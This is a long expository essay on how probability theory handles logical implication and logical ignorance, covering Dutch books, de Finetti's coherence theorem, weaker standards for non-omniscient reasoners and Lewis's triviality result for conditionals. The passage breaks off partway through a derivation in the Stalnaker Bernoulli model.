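# Probabilities for logical relations: coherence, implication and a second probability space over which events contain which

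## What coherence requires when one event contains another

The constraints that probability theory places on the probabilities of different statements often depend on logic. If one statement implies another, for example, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Anyone applying the theory therefore needs to know which statements imply which, and nobody knows this in full. Mathematicians can work for decades to find out whether one statement follows from others, and in everyday judgment people overlook implications they would immediately accept if shown. As a result, the probabilities people assign can contradict one another. The standard theory also has no way to represent uncertainty about whether one statement implies another. Since the 1950s, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have tried to add one, or to work out what someone without full logical knowledge can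 reasonably believe.

Let A be the statement "California is a US state in 2100" and B the statement "the US exists in 2100". Suppose someone asks a friend how likely A is. The friend thinks about how rarely states leave and answers 0.98. Some weeks later, asked about B, the friend thinks about wars and collapses and answers 0.95. Each answer is sensible by itself, but they can't both be right, because California can't be a state of a country that doesn't exist.

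### Events, sentences and credences

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, in as much detail as the problem needs. An event is a set of outcomes. A die roll has six outcomes, and "even" is the event {2, 4, 6}. A probability space consists of a set of outcomes, a family of events closed under "and", "or" and "not", and a probability for each event. In the usual picture, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi gives in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), Nature picks one outcome, and an observer can learn only which events in the family contain it.

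Logicians often attach probabilities to sentences rather than events. Each sentence corresponds to the event made up of exactly the outcomes in which it is true. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) uses valuations, which assign 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". One sentence implies another if every valuation that makes the first true also makes the second true. The corresponding relation between events is containment, written A ⊆ B, which means that every outcome in A is also in B. In the example, A ⊆ B because every outcome in which California is a US state in 2100 is also one in which there is a US in 2100.

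A credence is a person's or system's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. This definition doesn't require credences to obey the rules of probability or to concern the future. Hosni and Landes recall Émile Borel's point that it makes sense to be uncertain about how a coin has landed if nobody has looked at it. The same is true of logical facts, which are settled before anybody checks them.

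### The inequality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) lists three rules for probabilities of sentences. No probability is negative. A tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens, has probability 1. The third rule, additivity, is that if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

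Now suppose that A ⊆ B. Then B splits into two parts that don't overlap, A itself and whatever lies in B outside A, and additivity gives

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B). In the example, "B and not A" is the event that the US survives to 2100 without California. The friend's answers would give it a probability of 0.95 − 0.98 = −0.03.

Implications often need several premises, and in 1966 Patrick Suppes proved a version of the inequality for these cases. The improbability of the conclusion, or 1 minus its probability, cannot exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities. With a single premise this is the original inequality, which the friend violates by giving B an improbability of 0.05 when A's is only 0.02. If a conclusion needs two premises with probability 0.98 each, its probability can be as low as 0.96. With fifty such premises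 the lower bound is 0, so a person can coherently be nearly sure of every step in a long argument and still doubt its conclusion.

### The bets

The classic argument for why the friend should care about a negative number that appears only when somebody does the subtraction uses bets. Frank Ramsey mentioned the argument in passing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made it central to his work, above all in *La prévision* (1937). A bet on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with credence q in the statement regards q as a fair price for the bet and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the person's own credences but together lose the person money in every possible case.

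An opponent who has noticed that A implies B can make a Dutch book against the friend by selling the friend a bet on A for 0.98 and buying a bet on B from the friend for 0.95. The opponent is then 0.03 ahead before the bets pay out.

| How 2100 turns out | Opponent pays out on A | Opponent collects on B | Opponent's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US exists and includes California | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
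| The US exists without California | 0 | 1 | 1.03 |
| The US does not exist | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The opponent needs no opinion about the future of the United States, only the implication and the two prices.

This is weaker than it looks as an argument about money. The friend can decline to bet, and an opponent who mistakenly took the other side of both bets would give the friend a sure gain of at least 0.03. The philosopher Alan Hájek used that symmetry to build a mock argument for incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses it along with his repair, which is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person then also takes a sure gain when someone offers it, so incoherence loses that advantage but still exposes people to a sure loss. The 0.03 is probably best read as a symptom of the friend putting a higher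 price on the bet on A than on the bet on B, even though the bet on B pays whenever the bet on A does and in some other cases too.

### De Finetti's theorem

Credences are coherent if they agree with at least one probability distribution over the logically possible cases. De Finetti defined coherence through bets, as the absence of a Dutch book, and proved that the two definitions are equivalent for finitely many events.

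Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023), in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, set the problem up as follows. A person announces credences β₁, …, βₙ in the events a₁, …, aₙ. An opponent picks a stake σᵢ for each event, positive to buy the bet from the person and negative to sell it. In a possible case v, where v(aᵢ) is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the person ends up with

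σ₁(β₁ − v(a₁)) + … + σₙ(βₙ − v(aₙ)).

The credences are coherent if no choice of stakes makes this sum negative in every case. According to the theorem, they are coherent exactly when some probability function P has P(aᵢ) = βᵢ for every i. With stakes of −1 on A and +1 on B, the friend's sum is −0.03 + v(A) − v(B). Since v(A) is never larger than v(B), the friend loses at least 0.03 in every case.

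The proof has an easy half and a geometrical half. The easy half assumes that some probability function P agrees with the credences. We can then average the person's balance over all the cases, weighting each case by its probability. The average of v(aᵢ) is P(aᵢ), which equals βᵢ, so every term averages to zero, and so does the balance. Numbers that are all negative cannot average to zero, so the person avoids a loss in at least one case. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved this half independently in 1955. The argument needs it because otherwise a person who obeyed the rules might still lose in every case.

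For the other half, we can draw each possible case as a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the statements. The three cases for A and B give the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A probability distribution gives each case a weight, and the credences that agree with it are the weighted average of the points. The coherent pairs of credences therefore fill the triangle with these corners. The logician Jeff Paris generalized this idea. As Hosni and Landes state it, credences are coherent if and only if they are a convex combination of truth values, meaning a weighted average whose weights are not negative and add up to 1.

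The friend's pair (0.98, 0.95) lies just outside the triangle, beyond the edge that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A straight line can always separate a figure of this kind from a point outside it (with more statements, a plane or hyperplane does so), and the line's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book. Here the line runs parallel to the long edge, between it and the friend's point. Its coefficients are −1 for A and +1 for B, so the opponent sells one bet on A and buys one on B. With n events there are at most 2ⁿ cases, so the figure includes its own boundary and its distance from any outside point is greater than zero.

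Coherence alone does not determine which of the friend's answers should change. The pairs (0.95, 0.95), (0.98, 0.98) and (0.96, 0.97) all lie in the triangle, but so does (0.10, 0.20), which most people would call a much worse forecast. The distance from the original answers to the triangle is one way to measure how incoherent they were.

### Where logical omniscience comes in

The table of bets has three rows, although two statements have four combinations of true and false. It omits the row in which California is a US state and the US does not exist. If that row is included, the opponent's gain there is 0.98 − 0.95 − 1 = −0.97, so the bets no longer form a Dutch book. In the drawing, adding the point (1, 0) to the other three expands the triangle to the full square, and every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 becomes coherent.

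So the friend's two answers are coherent if all four cases are possible, but incoherent once "A and not B" is ruled out. Bounds that Maurice Fréchet established in 1935 show how much probability the answers put on that missing case. The probability of "A and B" is at most 0.95, the smaller of the two answers, and at least 0.98 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.93. Since A has probability 0.98, that leaves between 0.03 and 0.05 for "A and not B". The smaller figure is the sum the opponent can be certain of collecting, because the friend has paid a net 0.03 for a pair of bets that could show a profit only if A happened without B, which is impossible.

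De Finetti's theorem takes the list of possible cases as given. That list already reflects every implication among the statements, because it leaves out any case that would violate one. A person therefore needs something very close to logical omniscience, or knowledge of every logical consequence of what they believe, to be coherent whatever the statements happen to be. The rules themselves assume these logical relations, since the second mentions tautologies and the third mentions sentences that cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, following Ernest Adams, that probability theory presupposes classical logic. Hosni and Landes observe that de Finetti made the same assumption without stating it.

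How much logic goes into the list is partly a matter of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books distinguishes three versions of the rules. The weakest gives probability 1 only to the tautologies of "and", "or" and "not". It leaves out "if b has F, then something has F", a logical truth that is not a tautology in this narrow sense, even though anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. A stronger version covers all logical truths but still leaves out "nothing is both red and green all over". The strongest covers every necessary truth. The California example belongs near the strongest version, because a truth table treats A and B as unrelated letters, and striking out the fourth row takes some knowledge of what a state is.

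The weakest grade can be checked mechanically with a truth table, but thirty independent letters already require over a billion rows. For logical truth in general, no procedure decides every sentence. This makes it unclear what "sure loss" should mean. If it means a loss that somebody could always detect by a mechanical test, then the rule that every logical truth gets probability 1 is too strong. If it means a loss that the person could foresee, then someone who gives positive credence to a contradiction that nobody has discovered does not face a sure loss. The opponent has the same problem, since making the book requires the logical knowledge that the person lacks.

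This problem is most severe in mathematics. Shalizi considers the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. For the conjecture to have a probability, the outcomes must be something like mathematical worlds that all satisfy the accepted axioms. If the conjecture follows from the axioms, it is true in all of these worlds and its probability is 1, and if its negation follows, its probability is 0. A mathematician who is 90 per cent confident in the conjecture has a credence that fits neither case.

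*Bayesianism in Math* considers some ways to avoid giving a conjecture probability 0 or 1. One is to remove the conjecture from the family of events and bound its probability using the events it contains and the events that contain it. But those events also have probability 0 or 1, so the bounds are useless. Another is to require additivity only for finitely many events, which does not help because every proof is finite. The paper concludes that an agent who satisfies the theory has no need to do mathematics and is therefore a very bad model of a mathematician.

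One can reply that coherence is an ideal, and that people's failure to meet it is no argument against it. This reply has some force in the friend's case, because the friend would accept the implication on hearing it and would want to change an answer. It is less convincing for someone who has no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable there than full confidence. That looks right, even if the sentence turns out to be a logical truth and the 0.5 was therefore open to a sure loss.

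### Four readings of "A implies B"

The obvious remedy is to let the friend be unsure about the implication too, and ask how probable it is that A implies B. This question has at least four readings, with different answers. We can distinguish them using a roll of a fair die. For now, let A be "the die shows an even number" and B be "the die shows six".

The material conditional, "not A, or B", is an event in the same space as A and B. Here it is {1, 3, 5, 6}, so its probability is 4/6, or 2/3. It fails only when A happens without B, which makes it easy to compute but a poor match for what people usually mean by "if". For example, a die that shows six cannot show two, but the material conditional "if the die shows six, it shows two" has probability 5/6 because sixes are rare.

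The conditional probability P(B|A) is the share of A's probability that also belongs to B, in symbols P(A and B)/P(A). For the die it is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, since one of the three even faces is a six. It has no value if A has probability zero. Jahn and Scheutz (2023), in *Generalizing Probabilistic Material Implication and Bayesian Conditionals*, compare the two quantities, and their relations give

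P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)).

For the die, this gives 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, as expected. The material conditional is always at least as probable as B given A, and the two probabilities are equal when A is certain or when B is certain given A.

They also study a family of intermediate quantities that makes the difference easy to see. Let γ be a number from 0 to 1 and compute

(P(A and B) + γP(not A)) / (P(A) + γP(not A)).

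With γ = 0, the rolls outside A do not count, and the result is the conditional probability. With γ = 1, they all count in favour of the implication, and the result is the probability of the material conditional. With γ = 1/2, they count at half weight, which gives 5/9 for the die. Every member of the family is calculated from probabilities in the original space.

Whether one event contains another depends on which outcomes belong to each, so changing the probabilities in a space cannot alter it. If A is "even" and B is "six" on a die, A ⊆ B fails whatever the roll, because 2 is even and is not six. Containment is closely linked to the material conditional. Corsi and colleagues state the link algebraically: A ⊆ B holds exactly when "not A, or B" is the sure event, the one that contains every outcome. An event can have probability 1 without being the sure event. If the die is loaded so that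 2 and 4 never come up, "not even, or six" has probability 1, and so does six given even, but containment still fails because 2 and 4 remain in the set of outcomes.

The entailment statement A ⊢ B means that the sentence A logically implies the sentence B. Containment is a relation between the sets of outcomes that go with the sentences, and it can hold without entailment. In the California example, containment holds if every outcome is a real way for 2100 to go, but entailment by logic alone needs a further premise about states and countries. Different sentences can also have the same event, as "the die shows an even number" and "the die does not show an odd number" do. Any event that contains one then contains the other, but a person can see that a third sentence follows from the first of these and miss that it follows from the second.

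Neither containment nor entailment can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 in the original space. That space assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, and "A ⊆ B" is a relation between two such sets. One could represent the relation as an event, using the whole space if it holds and the empty set if it fails, but then its probability would be 1 or 0, which is the same problem as with the Riemann hypothesis. A probability such as 0.9 requires possibilities that differ on whether the containment holds.

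Probabilities for these relations come from a second probability space, whose outcomes are possible patterns of containment or entailment among the original statements. Suppose A means "even" on a die roll, and a coin toss has decided whether B means "six" or "at least two", but we haven't seen the result. A ⊆ B fails on the first meaning and holds on the second, so its probability is 1/2 until we learn which was chosen. Rolling the die would not change this probability, because it comes from the coin toss.

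Real logical ignorance involves no coin, so the probabilities in the second space need another source. The possible patterns of containment are also limited. If A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C, so no possible pattern includes the first two relations without the third. Whoever lists the outcomes of the second space must already know this.

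## Weaker standards for reasoners who do not know all of logic, from 1950

Before anyone built a second probability space, statisticians and philosophers kept the ordinary rules of probability but stopped requiring a reasoner to know every implication among the statements. They applied the rules only to the implications that the reasoner had noticed, or could notice with limited effort.

### Probabilities that change through thought

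The British statistician I. J. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, treated probability theory as the logic of degrees of belief rather than their psychology. He nevertheless observed that a person's probabilities can change through thought alone. The standard theory does not allow this, because in it probabilities change only when new evidence comes in, and calculation only draws out what the old evidence already implied.

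Good later called such probabilities "evolving" and then "dynamic", and in a 1977 essay he connected them with computer chess. The rules and the position already determine who wins with best play. A program can't search that far, so it might give White a 60 per cent chance of winning, then change this to 75 per cent after looking two moves deeper, even though the position is the same and the program has received no outside information. Good's idea describes something real, but it doesn't specify which probabilities are acceptable while the calculation is unfinished.

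In 1967 the American statistician Leonard Savage raised a related difficulty for his own theory of personal probability. Suppose someone has to bet on whether a remote digit of pi is 7. A sensible price for a bet that pays 1 is 0.10, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. But the theory gives the statement a probability of 1 or 0, so 0.10 is wrong whatever the digit is. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but couldn't prove it.

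### What a person has not ruled out

Savage's passage is the starting point of the philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). According to the Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if bets based on them would lose money in every possible case. Hacking counted a case as possible for a person if the person does not know it to be false. On this reading, the rules of probability apply only across the logical relations that the person knows. A person may therefore give a logical truth a probability below 1 unless they know that it is a logical truth.

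The friend who gave probability 0.98 to California being a US state in 2100 and 0.95 to the US existing then therefore did nothing wrong until they noticed that the first implies the second and could rule out the first being true without the second.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, calls a case personally possible if the person's experience and reasoning have not ruled it out. To explain why these cases should be the ones that matter, he considers stricter standards that count fewer cases. If only the actual world counted, people would be irrational whenever another choice would in fact have turned out better, which confuses bad luck with bad judgment. If the only worlds that counted were those that respect the real identities of things, someone who doesn't know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man could be irrational for betting as if they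 were two. It seems wrong to call this lack of information a failure of reason. Pettigrew argues that the same goes for someone who hasn't yet reasoned far enough to rule out a world with the usual axioms of arithmetic and only finitely many primes.

The change also affects an argument for coherence that doesn't involve money. We can measure the error of a credence by squaring its distance from the truth value, 1 or 0, and add up the errors. For any incoherent set of credences, some other set has a smaller total error in every possible case. For the friend's 0.98 and 0.95, one such set is 0.965 for both statements. If the US exists and includes California, the change to 0.965 lowers the total error from 0.0029 to about 0.0025, and it also lowers the error in the other two possible cases. But if California could be a state without there being a US, the change would raise the total error in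 that case from 0.903 to 0.932. A person who hasn't ruled that case out therefore has no guarantee that 0.965 for both statements is more accurate.

Hacking's standard concerns credences at a single time. Pettigrew adds a rule for updating them after noticing an implication. The person finds weights on the open cases that reproduce the old credences, drops the cases the new reasoning excludes, and rescales the remaining weights so they add up to 1. The friend's answers fit several sets of weights. At one extreme, the weights are 0.95 on both statements being true, 0.03 on California without the US and 0.02 on neither. Dropping the 0.03 and dividing by 0.97 gives about 0.979 for each statement. At the other extreme, the weights are 0.93 on both, 0.05 on California without the US and 0.02 on the US without California. Dropping the 0.05 and dividing by 0.95 gives about 0.979 for California and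 1 for the US.

So the answer about California hardly changes, and the answer about the US rises by at least 0.029. This is more guidance than coherence gave, but I suspect many people in the friend's position would do the opposite.

They would lower the figure for California, because they had thought more carefully about wars and collapses. The rule does not account for one answer being better considered than the other. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to revise in another way is open to a Dutch book spread over time, with some bets before the learning and some after. But the proof is about plans, and a friend who has never thought of the implication has no plan for how to revise on discovering it.

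### Impossible worlds and limited inferences

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka met the same problem in the logic of knowledge. In this logic, a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with what they know. If the person knows A, and A implies B, then B is also true in all of those worlds, so the person automatically knows B. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Hintikka admitted worlds that look possible to the person but contain a hidden contradiction.

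He admitted only some combinations of true and false, using models by Veikko Rantala in which examining a world is like drawing balls from an urn whose contents may change between draws. "Every ball is red" and "we can draw a ball and then a second one that is not red" contradict each other for an ordinary urn, but both can be true if somebody can swap the balls after the first draw. A person who looks only one draw ahead can't tell the two urns apart. Looking further ahead leaves fewer of these deceptive worlds.

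Haim Gaifman, a logician who had worked out in 1964 how to assign probabilities to sentences with "all" and "some", limited the reasoning instead of adding worlds. His *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) starts from a finite set of sentences the reasoner is considering and a limited stock of inferences among them. The reasoner's credences need to be coherent only across these, a requirement called local coherence. An implication whose proof uses sentences outside the set does not constrain the credences.

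A single example shows how these standards differ. Somebody has picked a whole number n and hidden it, and a reasoner gives credences to three sentences:

- A: n is one more than a multiple of 3.
- B: n is two more than a multiple of 3.
- C: n² is one more than a multiple of 3.

C is true exactly when A or B is, because (3k + 1)² = 9k² + 6k + 1 and (3k + 2)² = 9k² + 12k + 4 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, while the square of a multiple of 3 leaves no remainder. The logical structure comes from an example of Pettigrew's, in which C is the sentence "A or B". Each row of the table gives a set of credences that satisfies the condition in that row but not the condition in the row below.

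| What the reasoner has worked out | Condition on the credences | Example (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | None | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| A implies C, and B implies C | C is at least as high as A and as B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 |
| C is true exactly when A or B is | C is also no higher than A + B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 |
| A and B also cannot both be true | C equals A + B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 |

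The standard theory accepts only credences that meet the last condition. Hacking's version applies the condition that matches what the reasoner knows, so a reasoner who learns more moves down the table. Gaifman's version gives the second condition if the only available inferences run from A to C and from B to C. Such a reasoner has squared 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 but hasn't yet tried 3k, and so can still have a high credence in C with low credences in A and B.

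For Hintikka the answer depends on how the sentences are written. A is the statement that n = 3k + 1 for some k, and a shallow examination of such statements may not reveal their connection with C. With a deep enough examination, only the standard credences remain. But if C is written as "A or B", even a shallow examination gives the third condition, because "and", "or" and "not" have their ordinary meanings in the urn models. Hintikka's worlds therefore don't model a student who fails to work through a long truth table.

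People can also be unsure which logic is right. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, considers a colour patch on the border between red and orange, and people who doubt that it must be either red or not red. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to its being clearly red, 0.1 to its being clearly not red and 0.3 to its being neither. Acceptable credences are still weighted averages of truth values over the cases the logic allows, so the probability of "the patch is red or not red" depends on its truth value in the third case. In one three-valued logic the sentence is not true in that case, and if it counts as 0 there, its probability is 0.7. On another view the sentence is true in that case although neither half is, so its probability is 1. This breaks the additivity rule, because the probabilities of the two halves add up to only 0.7.

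### Does the weaker standard still require anything?

With all eight combinations of A, B and C open, any three numbers between 0 and 1 are acceptable as credences in A, B and C. The reasoner may be certain of A and certain that C is false. This permissiveness is the main objection to impossible worlds without constraints, because if a person can always add another impossible world, no credences are ever incoherent.

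The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci raised a version of this objection against a rule that follows from Pettigrew's standard. The rule requires people to be certain of whatever is true in all their personally possible cases. Dogramaci suspected that it was empty, because any statement might seem possibly false to somebody. Pettigrew replies that the rule can constrain each person even if there is no single sentence that everyone must be certain of. For example, he has taught and proved "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" many times, so he has ruled out every case in which it is false. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be breaking the rule.

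The reply works for people who have done some reasoning, but the rule still requires almost nothing of someone who has done none. Hacking saw this problem and answered it with a theorem that Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision, as judged beforehand, and raises it if the information might change the decision. Calculation takes time and effort, so Pettigrew weighs the expected gain against them.

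Suppose naming Savage's digit correctly wins $100. A guess has an expected value of $10 and a correct computation is worth $100, so the computation is worth doing if it costs less than $90. We can criticize a person for refusing to spend five cents on it, but not for refusing to spend $200. We expect more from a logic teacher than from a first-year student for the same reason. Both may be unsure of a formula when they first see it, but the teacher can check it with much less effort.

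This is a plausible account of logical laziness, though it works best where the gain is easy to estimate. For the digit, the ten equal chances are obvious. For an unproved conjecture, someone would have to estimate how likely an hour's work is to produce a proof, and what a proof would change. A careful estimate might take longer than the hour, so Savage's worry about the effort of thinking applies to the estimate too.

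The standard can also be too strict, because a person might fail to notice that some sentence is true in all the remaining cases. Pettigrew replies that the person's own thinking had to rule out the other cases, and that this can't happen without the person realising it. This reply seems hasty. If somebody rules out "A without B" on Monday and "B without C" on Tuesday, no remaining case has A without C, but the person may never have thought about A and C together. Hacking himself had pointed out that someone can know p, know that p implies q, and still not know q because they haven't put the two together.

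Gaifman's approach avoids this only if B is outside the set of sentences. If B is included, the credence in A still can't be higher than the credence in C, because it is no higher than the credence in B, which is no higher than the credence in C. The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias Skipper object more broadly that Hacking's theory doesn't describe what ordinary people can and cannot infer with limited resources. Pettigrew largely accepts this. His rules cover when to reason and what to do with the result, and he leaves it to others to explain how the reasoning works.

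### The same bets with two kinds of secret

If ignorance of an implication is just a lack of information, losing money because of it should be no worse than losing to someone who has observed more facts about the world. We can compare these losses with one pair of bets. Somebody has drawn a whole number n at random from 1 to 100. Let A now be "n is even" and B be "n² is even". A implies B, but a seller who has never thought about squares treats them as independent, giving probability 0.5 to each and 0.25 to "A and B".

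At those credences, the seller will sell a bet on "not A" for 0.50 and a bet on "A and B" for 0.25. A buyer who knows the implication buys both for 0.75. If n is odd, the first bet pays 1. If n is even, so is its square, and the second bet pays 1. The buyer therefore makes 0.25 whatever n is. The seller thought the price was fair because the seller's credences give a probability of 0.25 to a third case, in which n is even, its square is odd, and neither bet pays.

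Now suppose two coins lie under cups, with A for "the first shows heads" and B for "the second shows heads". The seller again assigns probability 0.5 to each and 0.25 to both. The buyer watched someone set out the coins and knows that this person turned the second to heads whenever the first was heads. The buyer can make the same two purchases and be just as sure of receiving 1.

The standard theory calls only the first seller incoherent. The list of possible outcomes for the coins includes heads followed by tails, even though the person who laid them out prevented it. No such list includes an even number with an odd square. To the sellers, the two situations look the same. Each seller loses because they leave open a case that the buyer can exclude.

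The first seller could still have found the implication by reasoning alone, since the square of 2k is 4k², whereas thinking would not have told the second seller how somebody had arranged the coins. This makes the first seller easier to criticise, but the criticism depends on how short the calculation is. If mathematicians had taken a century to prove the implication, it would be strange to call the first seller irrational and the second merely uninformed.

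### How far the likeness goes

One argument for treating logical and empirical ignorance alike compares Borel's unseen coin, here shut in a box, with the question of whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of pi is odd. A credence of 0.5 gives some probability to a falsehood in both cases. More computing power would settle only the digit, and a device that sees through boxes would settle only the coin. The person lacks something different in each case, but that alone doesn't show that the uncertainty is of a different kind.

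One argument against giving each parity of the digit a credence of 0.5 is that a false mathematical statement implies everything. If the wrong parity implies that the bettor wins a billion dollars, a half chance of that parity seems to make any bet on it worth half a billion. But to derive that win, the bettor needs a proof that the parity is wrong, and someone with that proof would no longer give it a credence of 0.5.

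Cryptographers check whether a large number is prime by choosing smaller numbers at random and using each in a test that primes always pass. If the large number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible choices make it fail, so its probability of passing fifty independent tests is at most 1 in 4⁵⁰, or less than 1 in 10³⁰. To turn this figure into a credence that a particular number is prime, a person needs a credence from before the tests, and so must already have given an arithmetical statement a probability between 0 and 1.

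A more serious difference appears when we change our credences. To find how likely something is if the coin shows heads, we keep the cases with heads and compare their weights. But we might also ask how likely P = NP is if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. (P = NP is the unproved claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) If the digit is actually even, no consistent world has it odd, and an inconsistent world in which every consequence holds would make every statement true. Hacking's cases avoid this because they can contain a falsehood without all of its consequences. But his standard doesn't determine how much weight to give the cases with an odd digit where P = NP holds and those where it doesn't, so the conditional probability could be almost anything.

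Observation and thought are also easier to separate when a question is empirical. A person can work out what to do about the coin without opening the box. With a logical question, working out what to do may itself reveal the answer, or the answer to another question the person had not meant to look into.

A further problem is whether to follow a policy that looked best before you learned a logical fact. In the thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*, a coin lands one way and someone asks you to pay. Had it landed the other way, they would have given you a much larger sum, but only if you are the kind of person who pays. Before the toss, it is worth being that kind of person. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin with the parity of the millionth digit of pi. Someone designing a decision procedure before computing the digit would want it to pay later, even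 after seeing a proof that the digit is even. By then, however, the request looks like a demand for money because 2 + 2 = 4.

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* applies the idea to two agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. The millionth digit of pi is odd, so the paperclip agent controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple agent would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before learning the digit, the paperclip agent would have agreed to swap control in both cases, because that turns a half chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips into a half chance of 10²⁰. The staple agent now asks for control because the paperclip agent would have agreed to this.

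Keeping such a bargain after seeing the result is awkward with an ordinary coin too. But there is a natural moment, just before the toss, when the agent doesn't know how the coin will land, and there is no such moment for logical facts. If agents should honour deals they would have made without knowing a digit of pi, it is unclear why they shouldn't also honour deals they would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

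Pettigrew defends one difference between logic and experience, but only for ideal agents. If thinking takes an agent no effort, Good's theorem gives it a reason to learn every logical truth that could affect its decisions or improve its accuracy. Observing the world may still take effort, so the agent need not know every empirical fact. This difference depends on how much effort thinking and observing take. An agent that could observe everything without effort but had to work for each step of a calculation would have a reason to learn every relevant empirical fact, but need not know every logical truth. For people, both take effort, and observing is sometimes much easier than calculating.

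## Conditionals as events in a larger space, from 1976

Under the weaker standards, a reasoner can miss an implication without being irrational, but the implication itself still has no probability. The most familiar sentence that could have one is "if A, then B". People can usually say how likely such a sentence is, and *Bernoulli Semantics and Ordinal Semantics for Conditionals* (Kaufmann, 2022) reports growing evidence from psychology that their answers match the conditional probability P(B|A). For example, if somebody has rolled a fair die out of sight, "if it's even, it's a six" seems to have a probability of 1/3.

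Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, set out to connect the meaning of conditional sentences with conditional probability. Philosophers call the resulting equation Stalnaker's thesis:

P(if A, then B) = P(B|A), whenever P(A) is greater than 0.

The philosopher David Lewis had a similar idea. According to Wolfgang Schwarz, Lewis suggested in an abandoned 1969 textbook project that conditional probabilities could be the probabilities of conditionals.

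If the equation holds, the conditional can't always be an event in the original space. When a die has six equally likely faces, every event has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6, but "if the die shows at most five, it shows one" should have a probability of 1/5. The conditional therefore needs a space with more outcomes. In *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), Lewis proved that adding outcomes is not enough.

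### Lewis's proof

Conditioning a probability function on an event means keeping only the outcomes in that event and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. This is the standard account of learning that the event has happened. Lewis assumed that a conditional means the same thing to people with different beliefs, and to the same person before and after learning something. The equation should then hold for every probability function that could represent somebody's beliefs, and conditioning one of these functions should produce another function of this kind.

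Write A → B for the conditional, and suppose that "A and B" and "A and not B" both have positive probability.

1. An event's probability is the average of its probabilities given B and given not B, weighted by how likely B and not B are. So P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | not B) × P(not B).
2. Condition P on B. The equation still holds, so P(A → B | B) = P(B | A and B) = 1.
3. Condition P on not B instead. By the same reasoning, P(A → B | not B) = P(B | A and not B) = 0.
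4. Put the 1 and the 0 into the average. This gives P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).
5. The equation also gives P(A → B) = P(B|A), so P(B|A) = P(B).

Learning A could then never change the probability of a statement that A leaves open. For the die, with A as "even" and B as "six", the proof would imply that the probability of B given A, which is 1/3, equals the probability of B, which is 1/6.

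Lewis gave up the equation. Kaufmann places him among the philosophers who explain the use of conditionals largely by pragmatic constraints. Ernest Adams instead gave up the assumption that a conditional is an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes his account as a theory of acceptance rather than truth, in which P(B|A) measures how acceptable the conditional is. No set of outcomes then makes the conditional true, so there is nothing to average. But his account covers only simple conditionals and leaves open how to treat a conditional inside a longer sentence.

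Many linguists follow Angelika Kratzer, who treats "if" as restricting another word in the sentence, such as "probably" or "must". *Triviality For Restrictor Conditionals* argues that Lewis's result is as much a problem for her analysis as for any other. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen continued to treat a conditional as an event whose probability equals the corresponding conditional probability, but gave up the claim that this equation still holds after conditioning.

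### Rolling until A comes up

In 1976 van Fraassen described a larger space in which each outcome is an infinite sequence of independent draws from the original space. For the die, an outcome is an endless series of rolls. Later writers call this the Stalnaker Bernoulli model.

A statement without "if" is about the first roll only. "The die shows six" is true of every sequence that starts with a six, so it keeps its probability of 1/6. "If A, then B" is true of a sequence when the first roll in A is also in B. For example, "if even, then six" is true of 3, 1, 6, …, because the first even number is a six, and false of 5, 2, 6, …, because the first even number is a two. Kaufmann compares this to Stalnaker's own theory of meaning, in which a conditional is true if B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. Here a random draw from the worlds where A holds replaces the closest one.

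The first A-draw can come at any point. For it to come at draw n and also lie in B, the n − 1 draws before it must all miss A. Adding up these cases gives

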